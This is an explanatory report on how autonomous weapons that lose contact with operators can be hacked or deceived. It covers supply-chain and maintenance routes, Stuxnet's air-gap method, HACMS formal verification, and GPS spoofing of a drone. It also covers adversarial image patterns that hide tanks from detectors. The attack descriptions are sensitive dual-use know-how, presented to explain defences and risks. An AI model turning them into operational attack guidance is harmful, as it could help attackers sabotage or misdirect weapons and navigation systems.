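# Cyber Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Weapons That Operate With Little or No Communication

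## What are these weapons, and why do they operate out of contact?

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. It carries its own sensors and computer, so it can keep working when nobody can reach it by radio. Armed forces want this ability because jamming, distance and terrain often cut the data link, the radio or satellite connection that carries commands to the weapon and sends its reports back.

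The same isolation creates a security problem. Modern autonomous weapons run on software, which has flaws that an enemy can exploit. While a weapon is out of contact, meaning that it cannot exchange messages with its operators, they cannot easily detect tampering, repair the weapon or stop it. Public evidence of cyber attacks on fully autonomous weapons is scarce. Most of what researchers know comes from tests of other weapons, incidents with ordinary drones and laboratory work.

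### Who selects the target

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after a person has switched it on, "can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention" (*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, 2026). Many governments share this definition. To engage a target means to apply force to it. The weapon's sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, speed or sound, and it strikes when the readings match a stored target profile, for instance the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who switched it on therefore does not know exactly what, when or where it will strike.

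This definition does not require artificial intelligence. Mines meet it, and so do some loitering munitions, which circle over an area while seeking a target. The definition excludes drones that only fly themselves to a point on a map and missiles that lock on to an object somebody picked beforehand, because in both cases a person chooses the target.

American policy makes finer distinctions, based on what the operator does. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US directive on autonomy in weapons, has a category for remotely operated platforms, such as ordinary piloted drones, which someone elsewhere actively controls. A semi-autonomous weapon may track a target, time the shot and home in by itself, but it engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank.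 An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets while an operator watches and can stop the attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these categories to common phrases in public debate, with a human "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised ones and "out of the loop" for full autonomy. Unlike the Red Cross definition, the directive excludes mines. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, so its wording may have changed.

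A broken data link affects each category differently. A remotely piloted drone follows its programmed lost-link behaviour, such as circling, landing or flying home. A semi-autonomous missile finishes the strike it has begun. A supervised autonomous weapon may keep its full ability to find and attack targets with no one supervising it. Unless it was designed to stop when the link breaks, it is then a fully autonomous weapon in practice until the link returns.

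That last case is still unusual. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons have an operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene, and many are fixed in place. Typical examples are the close-in guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. The security problem grows as militaries move from weapons like these to mobile ones that search for targets beyond their operators' reach.

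### How contact fails

Jamming is the cause of lost contact that has shaped the war in Ukraine. A jammer transmits noise on the frequency the drone's receiver uses, so the receiver can no longer pick out the operator's signal. The power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If a drone is ten kilometres from its operator and one kilometre from a jammer with the same power and antenna as the operator's transmitter, the noise arrives a hundred times stronger than the commands. A drone on its way to a target is usually flying away from its operator and towards the defender's jammer, which is why designers automate the final approach first.

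Distance can break a link even without enemy interference. Most drone radios need a roughly clear line between the antennas, and the curve of the Earth eventually blocks it. Over flat ground, a drone 50 metres up drops below the horizon of an antenna two metres above the ground at about 35 kilometres. Hills and buildings shorten that range. A relay aircraft or a satellite extends it, but adds a component that can fail or that an enemy can jam.

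Underwater vehicles are hard to communicate with because seawater conducts electricity and so absorbs most radio waves within a short distance. Only very low frequencies reach a submerged vehicle, and they carry little data. Sound travels much further, but at only about 1,500 metres a second, and anyone with a hydrophone can hear it. To exchange more than a few short messages, an underwater vehicle has to surface or raise an antenna.

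Sometimes a commander deliberately limits contact by ordering a weapon not to transmit, because a radio signal would give away its position. The weapon may still receive orders, but its operators get no confirmation that an order arrived and no report on the weapon's condition.

The most extreme reported case of weapons deliberately cutting contact comes from Ukraine. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), drawing on New Scientist, describes how ten quadcopters were sent towards the front near Bakhmut about two years earlier with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and how two Russian soldiers died. The drones cut their own communications link and searched for targets with onboard software, according to a later account from Small Wars Journal (2026). Flying without a constant live link was already fairly common in Ukraine, but this test differed because the drones had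 authority to select and kill targets without anyone's approval. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it.

### Minutes, hours, months

Most drones now in combat are out of contact only briefly. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last three kilometres in under two minutes. Public accounts of what happens in those minutes are fairly good and mostly describe semi-autonomous weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, which could pursue a target after the link failed, but only one that the operator had already selected. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight path after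 losing the signal and use computer vision to prioritise targets. In a US live-fire test in January 2026, one operator likewise assigned and authorised strikes for three drones, which then flew to three separate targets and hit them, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (2026), which was based on a press release by the software's maker.

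A strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia is harder to classify. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a gas station there and killed three civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) described the drone as fully autonomous. But operators had directed it to one specific gas station, according to the Ukrainian officials and the specialists cited by The Insider, and over the final stretch its software, reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, selected a target independently. Kramer (2026), reporting for The New York Times, wrote that the drone crashed into a wall before reaching its target. The drone meets the Red Cross definition, though only within a very small area, if its target was whichever tank matched the profile rather than the gas station, which people had chosen. Wreckage can show what software a drone carried, but it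 is weaker evidence of what that software did in the last seconds.

Other systems are also hard to label as simply autonomous or not. With software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer, a person marks an area and authorises the attack, and the drones then determine among themselves which will strike and when, according to The Decoder. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that a Swedish drone selected and bombed its own target but needed a map drawn by a human. Instead of a yes-or-no label, the Congressional Research Service's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) offers two scales: how specifically people have fixed the target in place, time and description, and how freely the weapon may act in pursuit of it. On this view, a weapon has a definite degree of autonomy only once someone has activated it for a particular mission, and the same drone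 is less autonomous over one car park for a minute than over a whole district for an afternoon.

Loitering munitions extend the period to hours, although small battery-powered ones stay up for less than one. The Israeli Harpy has been able to detect, attack and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s. Its autonomy is the least disputed in this group, perhaps because it simply homes in on a radar that is switched on. The evidence for newer models is weaker. Russia fielded the V2U in February 2025. It can operate where jamming blocks radio control, and it reportedly uses AI to find, select and attack targets. Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition, but Ukraine is at war with Russia and so is not a neutral source. A 2021 United Nations report on Libya led some analysts to conclude that the Turkish Kargu-2 had attacked without any connection to an operator,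 which its manufacturer, STM, disputes. Forces may also keep a person in control of a weapon that can act autonomously. Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision, according to Just Security.

The weapons that operate alone for weeks or months are mostly at sea. A naval mine can lie on the seabed for months or longer until a ship passes whose sound or magnetic field matches its settings. It is clearly autonomous, but a simple mine has no data link and little or no software for an attacker to alter, so long isolation does not by itself make a weapon easy to hack. Crewless vessels have far more software, but it is much less certain whether the vessel or a person selects the targets. The Arms Control Association described the Sea Hunter, a prototype submarine-hunting ship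 that can cross open seas without a crew for months at a time, as one of the autonomous weapon systems that the US Navy was testing. However, a ship on the surface can stay in contact by satellite, and a long voyage demonstrates autonomy in navigation, which does not count under the Red Cross definition. An armed underwater vehicle that selected its own targets would combine the difficulties of complex software, weeks at sea, and no contact between surfacings.

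### The security of an imagined patrol vehicle

Suppose a navy sends such a vehicle to patrol a strait for six weeks. It surfaces once a week for ten minutes to send a report and collect orders by satellite. The maker's engineers then find that the program that reads sea charts does not check whether a chart file's actual length matches the length stated in it, and that a malformed file can make the computer run instructions hidden inside the file. That flaw is a vulnerability. A file built to take advantage of it is an exploit, although some writers also use "exploit" for the flaw itself. If an enemy had found the flaw before the maker or the navy knew of it, the flaw would have been a zero-day, so called because the defenders have had no days to fix it.

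The attack surface is every point where an attacker could put data into the vehicle or take data out. It includes the satellite receiver, the sonar, the socket that technicians plug into at the dock, the card that carries the charts, and every component that a supplier delivered with software already installed. Disconnecting the radio removes one of these points and leaves the others. Engineers can reduce the attack surface further, which they call hardening, but they cannot eliminate it. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper by Kerstin Vignard of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), states that all systems have exploitable vulnerabilities.

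A patch is the software change that removes the flaw, in this case a few lines of code that check the length of the file. The maker may finish it within a day. But the vehicle is in the second week of its patrol, and until the patch reaches it, it still has a flaw that is publicly known.

Security engineers divide defence into tasks, four of which matter most here. Protection keeps attackers out, through hardening, passwords and encryption. Detection means noticing that someone has got in. Response limits the damage, for instance by cutting off the affected part or halting the mission. Recovery restores clean software and confirms that it works. For an office computer, people carry out all four continuously. For the patrol vehicle, most of the protection happens before it leaves the dock, and becomes less effective as attackers learn more. Detection normally depends on people reading activity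 records, which they cannot do for six days out of seven. On those days the vehicle can only check itself, with software that the intruder may already have altered. Response requires an order to reach the vehicle, and recovery may require the vehicle to return to the dock.

Vignard asked governments how a weapon's operators would know that it was working correctly and that nobody had compromised it if it operated where communications were impossible. At the time, governments' talks on autonomous weapons and their talks on cyber operations barely overlapped. Vignard also asked whether, if someone found a vulnerability in a weapon on a long deployment with little communication, the operators could patch it remotely, recall it, or at least start a fail-safe shutdown that would leave it in a harmless state. Each of these remedies needs either a message that reaches the weapon and that its software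 still acts on, or a mechanism that its designers built in before launch.

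## Can a weapon with no data link still be hacked?

A weapon with no data link can still be hacked, although an attacker loses the most direct way in. If the weapon receives no commands after launch, there are none to jam or forge. Vignard notes that some people therefore treat jamming as an argument for more autonomous weapons, which would make an arsenal more resilient.

Tests on ordinary aircraft give an idea of how much having no data link reduces the risk of hacking. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, hired professional hackers to attack a hobby quadcopter and a Boeing helicopter that could fly itself. The tests were part of HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme to make military vehicles harder to hack. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the hackers easily broke into the original quadcopter,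 for instance by hijacking its unencrypted communications or flooding it with messages.

Encryption stops the hijacking, but any aircraft that takes orders by radio still has two weaknesses that a weapon taking no orders in flight does not share. Nobody can stop an enemy from transmitting, so the enemy can always jam the link or flood the receiver with messages, even if the aircraft rejects them all. The aircraft must also obey its authorised operators, even if they order it to crash, and Cofer and colleagues see no straightforward defence against an attacker who has taken over an operator's identity. Shared standards increase the number of possible operators. Under STANAG 4586, the protocol that the helicopter used, any compliant ground station can control any compliant drone, so the drone must check how much authority each station has.

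The argument applies fully only to a weapon without a command receiver. Many weapons are out of contact because jamming or terrain has blocked their link, but their receivers stay on. An enemy who runs the jammer can switch it off and transmit to the weapon. A weapon under radio silence may also still accept commands. Designers can prevent such attacks by leaving out the receiver, but then nobody can recall the weapon.

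### Routes that do not need the operator's link

An attack can begin at a supplier. Armed forces get much of their autonomous technology from civilian companies, and Vignard warned that they may have to add military-grade security to components designed without it. A supplier's programmer can leave a backdoor, a hidden way past the normal controls, but an attacker can use an honest mistake in the code just as well. The attacker needs access to the supplier's staff, factory or software before the weapon's maker fits the component, perhaps years before launch. The HACMS hackers got into the original helicopter within an hour, through configuration and memory errors involving third-party components.

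Code planted in a weapon without a data link must carry its own trigger, such as a date or a position, and everything else it needs, because it cannot receive radio commands. The attacker cannot adjust the plan after launch, but the operators also cannot see that something is wrong and step in.

Attackers have a later opportunity during maintenance, when technicians plug in test equipment and memory sticks and load maps, target profiles and software updates from other computers. An attacker who has infected one of those devices, or recruited one of those technicians, can reach a weapon that never connects to any network. The last opportunity comes when the crew loads the mission. Operators who expect to lose contact must load everything the weapon will need, and they cannot correct a bad file after the weapon has left. A vehicle that stays at sea for six weeks passes through the workshop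 less often than a drone that returns every evening, so attackers have fewer opportunities to tamper with it, but technicians also inspect it less often.

After launch, a weapon still takes in signals from outside. The Harpy must receive radar signals to find its targets, and many weapons receive satellite navigation. An enemy can send false navigation signals or show the weapon altered images, which mislead software that is working as designed. An enemy can also hack the weapon through a receiver by sending data that makes its computer run the enemy's instructions, as the malformed chart file did on the patrol vehicle. This kind of attack targets the parser, the software that converts incoming data into a form the rest of the program can use. *HACMS*, DARPA's own account of the programme, attributes a significant fraction of successful hacks to faulty parsers.

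The attacker needs a transmitter within range, detailed knowledge of the receiver's software, and a signal complex enough to carry an attack. A receiver that only measures the strength and direction of a radar pulse gives the attacker much less to exploit than one that decodes messages. If the weapon transmits nothing, the attacker also has to find it and gets no reply to show whether the attack worked. The evidence that such an attack could work is the general record of flaws in parsers, which is weaker than a documented takeover of a weapon in flight would be.

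Weapons that have lost contact with their operators may still exchange messages with each other. Swarmer's drones, for example, coordinate to select which of them will strike. To attack through these messages, an outsider needs a radio close to the group and either its encryption keys or a flaw in the way its members handle messages. An attacker who already controls one member has valid keys, so encryption does not protect the others. While the operators are out of contact, nobody outside the group can notice a suspicious exchange or remove the member responsible, so the remaining weapons' own software must determine which messages to accept.

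Finally, an enemy can capture a weapon that has crashed or failed to explode. Its engineers can then extract the software, search for flaws and rehearse an attack on real hardware. This may take months and cannot affect missions already flown, but it can make every other kind of attack easier against weapons of the same type. If the weapon was out of contact when it disappeared, its owners may not know whether it sank or was captured, and so may not realize they need to change the keys.

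| Route | Remotely piloted | Supervised autonomous | Out of contact for the whole mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming the operator's link | Interrupts the mission | Removes the supervisor, but the weapon may carry on | No effect |
| Forged commands or a stolen operator identity | Can give full control | Can give control over anything the operator may order | Impossible if the weapon has no command receiver |
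| Suppliers' parts and code | Attacker may be able to direct planted code live | Attacker may be able to direct planted code live | Planted code must carry its own trigger and plan |
| Maintenance and mission loading | Pilot can compensate for a bad file | Supervisor can halt the attack | Nobody can correct the weapon after launch |
| Signals to other receivers | Pilot may notice odd behaviour | Supervisor may notice odd behaviour | Nobody is watching, but the attacker may get no feedback |
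| Links within a group | Pilots can take a suspect drone out of the group | Supervisor can stop the group | Members must judge each other's messages |
| Capture of one unit | Owners usually know roughly where they lost it | Owners usually know roughly where they lost it | Owners may not know that the enemy has it |

An enemy can attack a supervised weapon's data link, as with a piloted drone, and if jamming cuts off the supervisor, the weapon faces any other attacks without human oversight. If a weapon is out of contact from the start, the attacker must do most of the preparation beforehand, at a factory, in a workshop or on a captured unit, and the resulting code must then work without the attacker's help.

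### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a malicious program built to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, worked this way. Thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges separated uranium gas at the plant. The machines that control such plants are usually air-gapped, meaning no network connects them to the outside world. Security researchers first reported Stuxnet in June 2010. The security company Symantec published a long technical analysis, the *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, last updated in February 2011.

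Plant engineers write instructions for industrial controllers, the small computers that run valves and motors, on ordinary Windows computers and then connect the two. Stuxnet targeted those Windows computers. It spread through removable drives and local networks, using four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet patched, and it carried valid digital signatures from two companies whose certificates the attackers had compromised. Symantec traced about 12,000 infections to ten original ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. Its researchers suggest that a contractor or an insider brought the program into the plant, perhaps on a removable drive, but they call this speculation based on the program's features.

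A computer infected with Stuxnet could contact the attackers' servers for live commands and new code if it had an internet connection. The computers that mattered most probably had no connection, so the attackers built everything needed for the sabotage into the program itself. Newer copies could also update older ones over a local network without contacting the attackers.

*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reports that an early version of the code attacked the system designed to protect the centrifuges if some of them failed. It infected only controllers with a matching configuration, each of which managed the valves and pressure sensors for up to 984 centrifuges. On those controllers, it intercepted the signals between the legitimate program and the valves and sensors. Most of the time it passed the signals through, so the plant ran normally. During an attack, it cut off the legitimate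 program and tried to raise the gas pressure enough to damage the rotors. A later, simpler version manipulated the rotors' speed instead.

The amount of damage Stuxnet did is less certain. Vignard writes that it destroyed numerous centrifuges. Langner is more cautious, because there is no information on how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and the problems that international inspectors recorded at Natanz in 2009 could have had another cause. The recovered code is still strong evidence that, without live commands, malware can recognise its target, stay hidden and carry out a physical attack.

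Symantec's researchers estimated that Stuxnet may have taken five to ten core developers six months and required the plant's design documents and a replica of its equipment for testing. Someone attacking a weapon could use a captured unit as the replica. Langner thought that later attackers would need fewer resources, since they could reuse the general tactics against other targets. But a centrifuge hall stays in one place for years while engineers repeatedly connect their computers to it. A small drone that leaves its box for a single flight gives an attacker far fewer chances. A crewless vessel that returns to the same dock for maintenance over many years is a closer parallel.

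### Software that confines the intruder

Langner considered air gaps, anti-virus programs and patches the wrong lessons from Stuxnet. The HACMS researchers instead assumed that an intruder would get into some part of the aircraft, and they designed its software to confine the intruder to that part.

Their main tool was formal verification. Programmers usually look for errors by running a program on many inputs, but this can never cover every case. In formal verification, they describe mathematically what the program should do, then construct a proof that the code always does it. A computer checks the proof.

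The design was centred on seL4, a verified kernel. The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control over the hardware, so anyone who breaks it controls the whole computer. Heiser (2026) writes in *seL4* that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. At the usual estimate of one to three errors per thousand lines, that implies thousands of faults. The seL4 kernel has only about 10,000 lines. Even so, the first proof of its correctness took 11 person-years and was more than twenty times as long as the code.

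The kernel keeps programs apart. One program can change another's data or send it a message only with explicit permission, and the proofs establish that no program can gain more permissions than the designers' policy allows. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by members of the HACMS team, explains how this protected the quadcopter. One computer flew the aircraft, and a separate mission computer handled the camera and communications. The team assumed that the camera software was hostile and isolated it in a compartment with its own copy of Linux. A separate component held the encryption keys and passed only authenticated commands to the flight computer. An attacker who took over the camera software could therefore reach the flight controls only through that check.

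The hackers, known as the red team, then tried again with far more help than an enemy could normally expect. They had the design documents, source code, finished programs and results of the builders' own analyses. DARPA says they had six weeks to break into the rebuilt helicopter and every attempt failed. DARPA then gave them full administrator rights over the software inside the camera compartment, but they still could not reach any other part of the aircraft.

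In February 2017 the team repeated the exercise in flight over Arizona. One attack used an infected USB device to try to spread a virus from the data-logging software through the mission computer. Another, a simulated supply-chain attack, used rogue camera software to try to change the helicopter's route and send it into forbidden airspace. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safe operation of the helicopter. DARPA says two test pilots were at the controls, whereas the HACMS team's article describes a fully autonomous flight during which the safety pilot touched nothing.

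In its final report, quoted by Cofer and colleagues, the red team called the vehicles resilient "against most forms of attack". The team reported no memory corruption or isolation failures in the verified components. These accounts all come from people who built the software or paid for it. A partial outside check came in 2021, when DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to break into the quadcopter, and nobody succeeded.

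### What the proofs did not cover

The HACMS results are a serious challenge to Vignard's statement, well supported by US weapon tests, that all systems have exploitable vulnerabilities. But a proof covers only particular code and properties. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions, and several of them concern the same routes an attacker could take into an isolated weapon.

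The proof assumes that the hardware works correctly and that nobody has tampered with it, so it does not cover a supplier who alters a chip or an enemy who modifies the hardware of a captured unit. It also assumes that the kernel has already loaded correctly into memory, which leaves out about 1,200 lines of start-up code. An attacker who can replace the software during maintenance, before the computer starts, may therefore bypass the verified kernel. Devices that write directly to memory must also behave properly, or the designers must verify the software that drives them. The proofs cover secrets that leak through stored data but not timing channels, in which an attacker infers a secret from how long an operation takes.

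Other gaps were specific to the aircraft. The helicopter's flight computer kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system without the same proofs, because of the hardware it ran on. Cofer and colleagues judged this acceptable because the mission computer shielded the flight computer from the outside world. Much of the remaining new code used a language that rules out common memory errors, a weaker guarantee than a proof that the code behaves correctly. From the start, the guarantees excluded jamming and stolen operator identities. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) introduced an attack model that it presents as a threat both to the HACMS approach and to in-flight monitoring software used alone.

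A hijacked camera is a more serious problem for an autonomous weapon than it was for the HACMS helicopter. On the helicopter, a hijacked camera compartment could at worst send false data to the mission software, which checked that data before using it. An autonomous weapon relies on its sensors and recognition software to choose what to attack, so an intruder in that software could still report the wrong object as a target, even if isolation kept the intruder away from the engine and the encryption keys. The HACMS team's article acknowledges that the method works best when the division into compartments is enough to enforce the rule, and is less useful when safety depends on the behaviour of large trusted components.

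### Later tests and wider use

The US military has since begun testing the techniques on ordinary equipment. *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025) reports a 2024 test on a Polaris MRZR, a light military vehicle. A red team hacked the vehicle but could not make it do anything that its operator had not approved. The article also cites a forecast by DARPA, the programme's sponsor, that broad use of formal methods could eliminate 80 to 90 per cent of the military's cyber vulnerabilities.

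DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (June 2025) announced that the Air Force would use the tools on the MQ-9 Reaper, a large remotely piloted drone. This is the first of four demonstrations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software*. The others involve the Army, the Navy, and a joint NASA and Space Force team. According to DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone*, each project should last about 24 months and measure the gain in security and the cost, time and expertise required. DARPA also plans to fund smaller 18-month projects in which a red team attacks a system before and after the changes. Those comparisons should be more informative than a single success on a specially rebuilt aircraft.

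Adoption has been slower than the test results might suggest. In *Provable Security*, a Pentagon presentation from May, Shull (2026) counts more than 20 transfers of DARPA's tools to military acquisition programmes, but also lists obstacles, including a shortage of experts, unclear policy, the difficulty of fitting the tools into existing development work, and a belief that they cost too much. Shull proposes five levels of increasing rigour, so that a programme could begin with an automatically generated map of its software and a description of every valid input, and attempt full proofs only where it needs them. The presentation also quotes a Senate committee's view that formal methods can "prove the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities". The seL4 project promises less than that, since it assumes, among other things, that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

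Some of the technical gaps are closing. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the seL4 proofs, announced in June that it had proved correct a version of seL4 for systems that run critical and less critical tasks side by side. This first proof applies to RISC-V processors, and Proofcraft is to extend it to 64-bit Arm processors under a DARPA programme. In August it completed the proof that seL4 on 64-bit Arm stops programs from learning information without permission. The verified versions still run on a single processor core, although work on multicore versions is under way.

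Fewer flaws would also mean fewer urgent updates, which Mills and colleagues argue would let Army systems operate for longer without communications. They are less confident about artificial intelligence, because large neural networks give an enemy new ways to corrupt data and exploit the underlying algorithms. Collins Aerospace (2025) showed how current methods can be used around such software. Its team used a compartment on seL4 to run an unmodified program for coordinating several drones, and completed a simulated surveillance mission using real hardware. The kernel controlled everything that entered or left the compartment but did not verify the program's decisions.

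## How can its sensors and target recognition be misled?

An enemy can mislead an autonomous weapon without breaking into its computer, because the weapon acts on what its sensors measure. If false radio signals shift its calculated position by a kilometre, it searches the wrong area. If a printed pattern makes its recognition software miss a tank, the weapon flies past the tank. Isolating the programs from each other, as on the HACMS helicopter, would not prevent these errors.

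When jamming removes a signal, a weapon can usually detect the loss and fall back on another sensor or on its lost-link behaviour. Misleading information doesn't trigger this fallback because it arrives in the form the weapon's software is designed to accept. Unlike malware, which changes the software and can remain there from one mission to the next, this kind of deception lasts only while the attacker keeps transmitting the false signal or keeps the altered object in view.

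An operator supervising the weapon may not notice the deception, and when the weapon is out of contact, nobody is watching it. Vignard points out that machine-learning systems sometimes do surprising things that turn out to be right, so operators who are used to surprises no longer treat a surprise as a sign that something is wrong.

### False satellite signals

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the time that signals take to reach it. Each satellite broadcasts its own position and the time of transmission. The receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light, about 300 metres per microsecond, to get its distance from that satellite. Because the receiver's cheap clock is slightly wrong, it needs at least four satellites to solve for its three coordinates and the clock error.

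Spoofing means transmitting imitations of GPS signals, each with the delay that the real signal would have at the false position. Delaying them all equally would not move the calculated position, because the receiver would treat the extra delay as clock error. Civilian GPS signals have a public format and carry no digital signature that would prove their origin.

Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, describe a spoofer they built at the University of Texas to take over a receiver without leaving obvious clues. It first transmits imitations that match the real signals to within a few metres at the target's antenna, at a power too low for the receiver to pick up. It then raises the power slightly above that of the real signals. Once the receiver starts to follow the imitations, the spoofer gradually changes their delays. The team considers a receiver completely captured when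 each false signal is either two microseconds (about 600 metres) away from the real one or at least ten times as powerful.

On 19 June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, the team tried this on an unmodified Hornet Mini at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The Hornet Mini is a drone helicopter about 1.5 metres long, typical of the drones that police forces used at the time. It hovered about 18 metres above the ground while the spoofer transmitted from a hilltop 620 metres away. The receiver locked onto the false signals immediately. When the signals indicated that the drone was drifting, its autopilot flew in the opposite direction to compensate. In the last three demonstrations, they indicated that it was climbing, so it dived. A person using the manual override stopped one dive about 3 metres above the ground, according to the aviation magazine AIN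 (2012).

The Hornet Mini had an altimeter, a magnetometer and inertial sensors as well as a satellite receiver, and it took its height directly only from the altimeter. But the software that combined the readings used the vertical speed from the satellite receiver to predict the height before each correction from the altimeter. That was enough for the spoofer to force the drone down.

A spoofer breaks the autopilot's normal feedback, so the person operating the spoofer has to steer the drone and know its true position to within metres at every moment. In the test, Shepard and colleagues found it easy to make a drone crash but hard to control it precisely. An attacker who wants to land a weapon intact would therefore have to track it by radar or camera, which is difficult if the weapon is small and transmits nothing. A defender who only wants the weapon to miss needs far less precise control.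 The team estimated that more than 100 university researchers could build a comparable spoofer within a year, and that a low-cost commercial signal simulator could confuse a civilian drone.

### The captured RQ-170 and the drones over Ukraine

In December 2011, six months before the White Sands test, Iran captured an American RQ-170, a stealth surveillance drone that the CIA was operating. The drone had only minor damage to its underside. An Iranian engineer said in an interview that Iran had jammed its communication links, which made it switch to an autopilot that relied on GPS to fly back to its base in Afghanistan. False coordinates then supposedly made it land in Iran.

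Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims "highly questionable". The drone should have been using encrypted military GPS signals, which are extremely hard to imitate. Some experts have suggested that Iran got round this by jamming the military signals so that the drone fell back on civilian ones, but that depends on how its designers had programmed it. AIN treated the capture as real evidence of spoofing. Neither the CIA nor the Pentagon explained how Iran got the drone intact, according to *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs*, an account from WNCG, the university's wireless research group. The case is therefore weak evidence that spoofing can capture a military drone. The engineer's account is still a useful description of how an attack could work, with jamming to isolate the drone and deception to exploit what it does when isolated.

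In Ukraine, spoofing has become a routine air defence. Since 2024 the Ukrainian air force has listed many Russian long-range attack drones as lost from tracking without hitting anything, separately from those it shot down, and it credits electronic warfare with many of these losses. Some strayed into Belarus. Most of these drones fly to fixed coordinates and do not select their own targets, but an autonomous weapon that uses satellite navigation to find its search area would have the same weakness. The counts come from a country at war and do not separate spoofing from jamming, technical failure or unarmed decoys that ran out of fuel.

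### Navigating without satellites

Inertial navigation uses accelerometers and gyroscopes to calculate how far and in which direction the weapon has moved since its last known position. It needs no radio signal, so an enemy has none to imitate, but small errors accumulate. If an accelerometer has a constant error *a*, the error in position after time *t* is ½*at*². An error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, puts the position out by 18 metres after one minute and by 1.8 kilometres after ten. This accuracy may be good enough for a drone's final approach, but longer flights need either much better instruments or regular corrections from outside.

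Engineers can program a weapon to reject satellite positions that differ too much from its inertial estimate. This catches a sudden jump but is less effective against a slow shift that stays within the expected inertial error. That expected error grows the longer the weapon goes without a reliable correction. The patrol vehicle described earlier would be particularly exposed. After a week underwater, its estimate might be off by several kilometres, so when it surfaced for ten minutes, a false satellite position a few kilometres away could look like an ordinary correction. The vehicle would then carry the error through the following week.

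Camera-based navigation can correct a weapon's estimate of its position without a radio signal. The weapon compares the ground below it with stored images or maps to calculate where it is. To mislead it, an enemy would have to change the landscape convincingly or tamper with the stored images before launch. But the method works poorly over open water, where there is little to compare, and in darkness or cloud unless the weapon has a thermal camera or radar. Snow, floods and shelling can also make the ground look different from the stored images.

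Better receivers also help. Shepard and colleagues list digital signatures for civilian signals, meters that detect unusual radio power, and antennas that sense where a signal comes from, but say that even the most effective defences are not foolproof. Encryption stops an enemy from composing a false military signal, but does not by itself stop someone from recording real signals and retransmitting them with a delay.

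### Pictures that defeat a recognition model

A weapon that navigates accurately can still attack the wrong target, or none. Most modern recognition software uses a neural network, a program that developers train on thousands of labelled pictures. An adversarial input is one altered, often very slightly, to make the network give a wrong answer. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) cites experiments in which software identified altered pictures of school buses as ostriches, and turtles as rifles, mistakes that people looking at the same pictures would not make.

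In its simplest form, hiding an object is an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖*x*′ − *x*‖∞ subject to *D*(*x*′) = ∅

Here *x* is the original picture, *x*′ is the altered one, and *D* is the list of objects that the detector finds, which the attacker wants to be empty. The expression on the left is the largest change to any single pixel. The attacker keeps the model's settings fixed and adjusts the picture in small steps until the detector finds nothing, whereas training adjusts the settings to reduce the model's errors on a fixed set of pictures.

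Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, tested an attack on footage of real military vehicles, including a T-72 tank and a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, at distances of 1,000 to 4,500 metres. They laid a single faint pattern over every frame, changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. A pattern computed only from vehicles at 1,500 metres reduced the detector's median accuracy score at the other distances by more than 95 per cent. One computed from just two of the vehicles had a similar effect on the other seven.

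For this attack, the attacker has to break in to insert the pattern into the camera feed. The attacker also needs complete knowledge of the model, which an enemy might get by dismantling a captured weapon. Van Lier and colleagues describe the attack as a worst case that is generally unlikely to succeed. It is good evidence that military target recognition can be fragile, but weak evidence of what an enemy could do without breaking in.

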